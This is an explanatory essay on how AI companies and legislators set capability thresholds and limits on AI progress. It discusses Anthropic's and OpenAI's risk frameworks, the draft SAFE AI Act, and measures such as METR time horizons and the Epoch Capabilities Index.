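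In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 along with Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same model with stronger safeguards. The company judged this model to be below CB-2 too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes some results from its biology assessment, in which teams used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without it. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

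The assessment produced many numbers but no cutoff to compare them with. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision and thought this kind of judgement, which he calls "vibes", usually turns out well. But he wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

His worry about gradual change resembles Rizzo and Whitman's chain of precedents. Each model is only moderately more capable than the last, so an assessor who compares it mainly with the last one may never find a reason to stop. A number fixed in advance, say 20 working days, would give the assessor another point of comparison. But 15 days is an estimate by graders, and a plan that would take an expert 20 days to write can still be unworkable, so Anthropic could commit to a number that doesn't measure what matters.

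A number wouldn't necessarily end the argument either. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. If the threshold were a doubling, the best estimate would fall just under it, but much of the range would be above it.

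When a threshold is defined in words rather than numbers, much depends on what a company does when it isn't sure whether a model has reached it. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. In September 2026 it was somewhat unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the CB-2 threshold, and treated the model as below it. Anthropic may well have been less unsure the second time, but outsiders cannot compare how unsure it was in each case.

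A company's own standard can still be binding. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. These tests don't measure capability, so this wasn't a capability cutoff. But giving up a planned launch is expensive, so it is stronger evidence that a standard has force than models passing it.

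Companies can also rewrite these frameworks, and often do. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk its framework tracks. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, the sort of reciprocity that kept the 150-kiloton limit in place. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. By August it had also updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its risk report. The version of the CB-2 threshold it applied to Mythos 5.2 was therefore at most a few months old.

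Some of these changes may be improvements, since a threshold written in 2023 could easily address the wrong danger. But unlike drivers, who must follow speed limits set by a legislature, AI companies write their own thresholds, decide whether they have crossed them, and can revise them before the next model.

### Limiting growth by law

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government limit how fast AI models improve. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline in November 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a clause that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

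The clause contains no number, and neither does the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). In it, Jacobs says the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes". Leaving the number to an agency would help the bill adapt, but companies wouldn't know the limit until the agency acted. Two rival bills don't appear to set a numerical capability limit either. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

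When a law leaves a capability cutoff to be defined later, defining it may take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an earlier federal proposal for regulating abilities that nobody has an agreed way to measure, and for leaving CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies it would be measuring. The institute cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident four years after Congress passed it.

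Other proposals set numerical cutoffs for harm instead of capability. Under a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's SB 53 already uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk, which probably explains the choice. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a law that holds each company below a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of 11 per cent. All these figures are precise, but officials would have to apply them to forecasts of harm.

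A limit on capability growth needs a scale to measure it on. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Hours are easy to understand, and a limit of, say, one working week would be fairly memorable. But the estimates can be very imprecise. In February 2026 METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 6 to 98 hours. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. METR has found that time horizons double every four to seven months, depending on the period, so the range covered 16 to 28 months of progress. METR said the estimate was so rough because the model could do nearly all of METR's test tasks. Newer models need longer tasks, and each of those takes a person days to complete even once.

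The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, deals better with saturated tests. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, using a curve of this form:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it, and *k* is how sharply results improve around that point. Because tests of different difficulty sit on one scale, Epoch can add hard tests and phase out easy ones without starting again, which the European proposal can't do. The numbers on the scale are purely a convention, which Epoch set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A cutoff at 150 would at least be a round number that matches a well-known model's score.

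Epoch estimated in late 2025 that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before that. A law could limit growth to the old rate of 8 points a year. If each score is accurate to within 2 points, the difference between two scores is accurate only to within about 2.8 points (2 × √2). An inspector who checked every three months would have to detect growth of more than 2 points, which is smaller than the error. Checking once a year would work much better, but by then the company might have been over the limit for months.

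Lifland and colleagues suggest this index as a regulator's measure of capability, ideally with some private tests to make it harder to game. For one of their proposed caps, though, they use a simpler quantity, the time since a model finished training. To slow the use of AI in AI research, they would let companies use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Anthropic has voluntarily tried a much weaker version. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

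An inspector can check a model's age against a date without deciding what the model can do. Mary Warnock saw the same advantage in a limit on embryo research set in days. A model's age is also known in advance. But developers often keep training a model after its release, so they would need a rule for when an update makes it a new model and resets its age.
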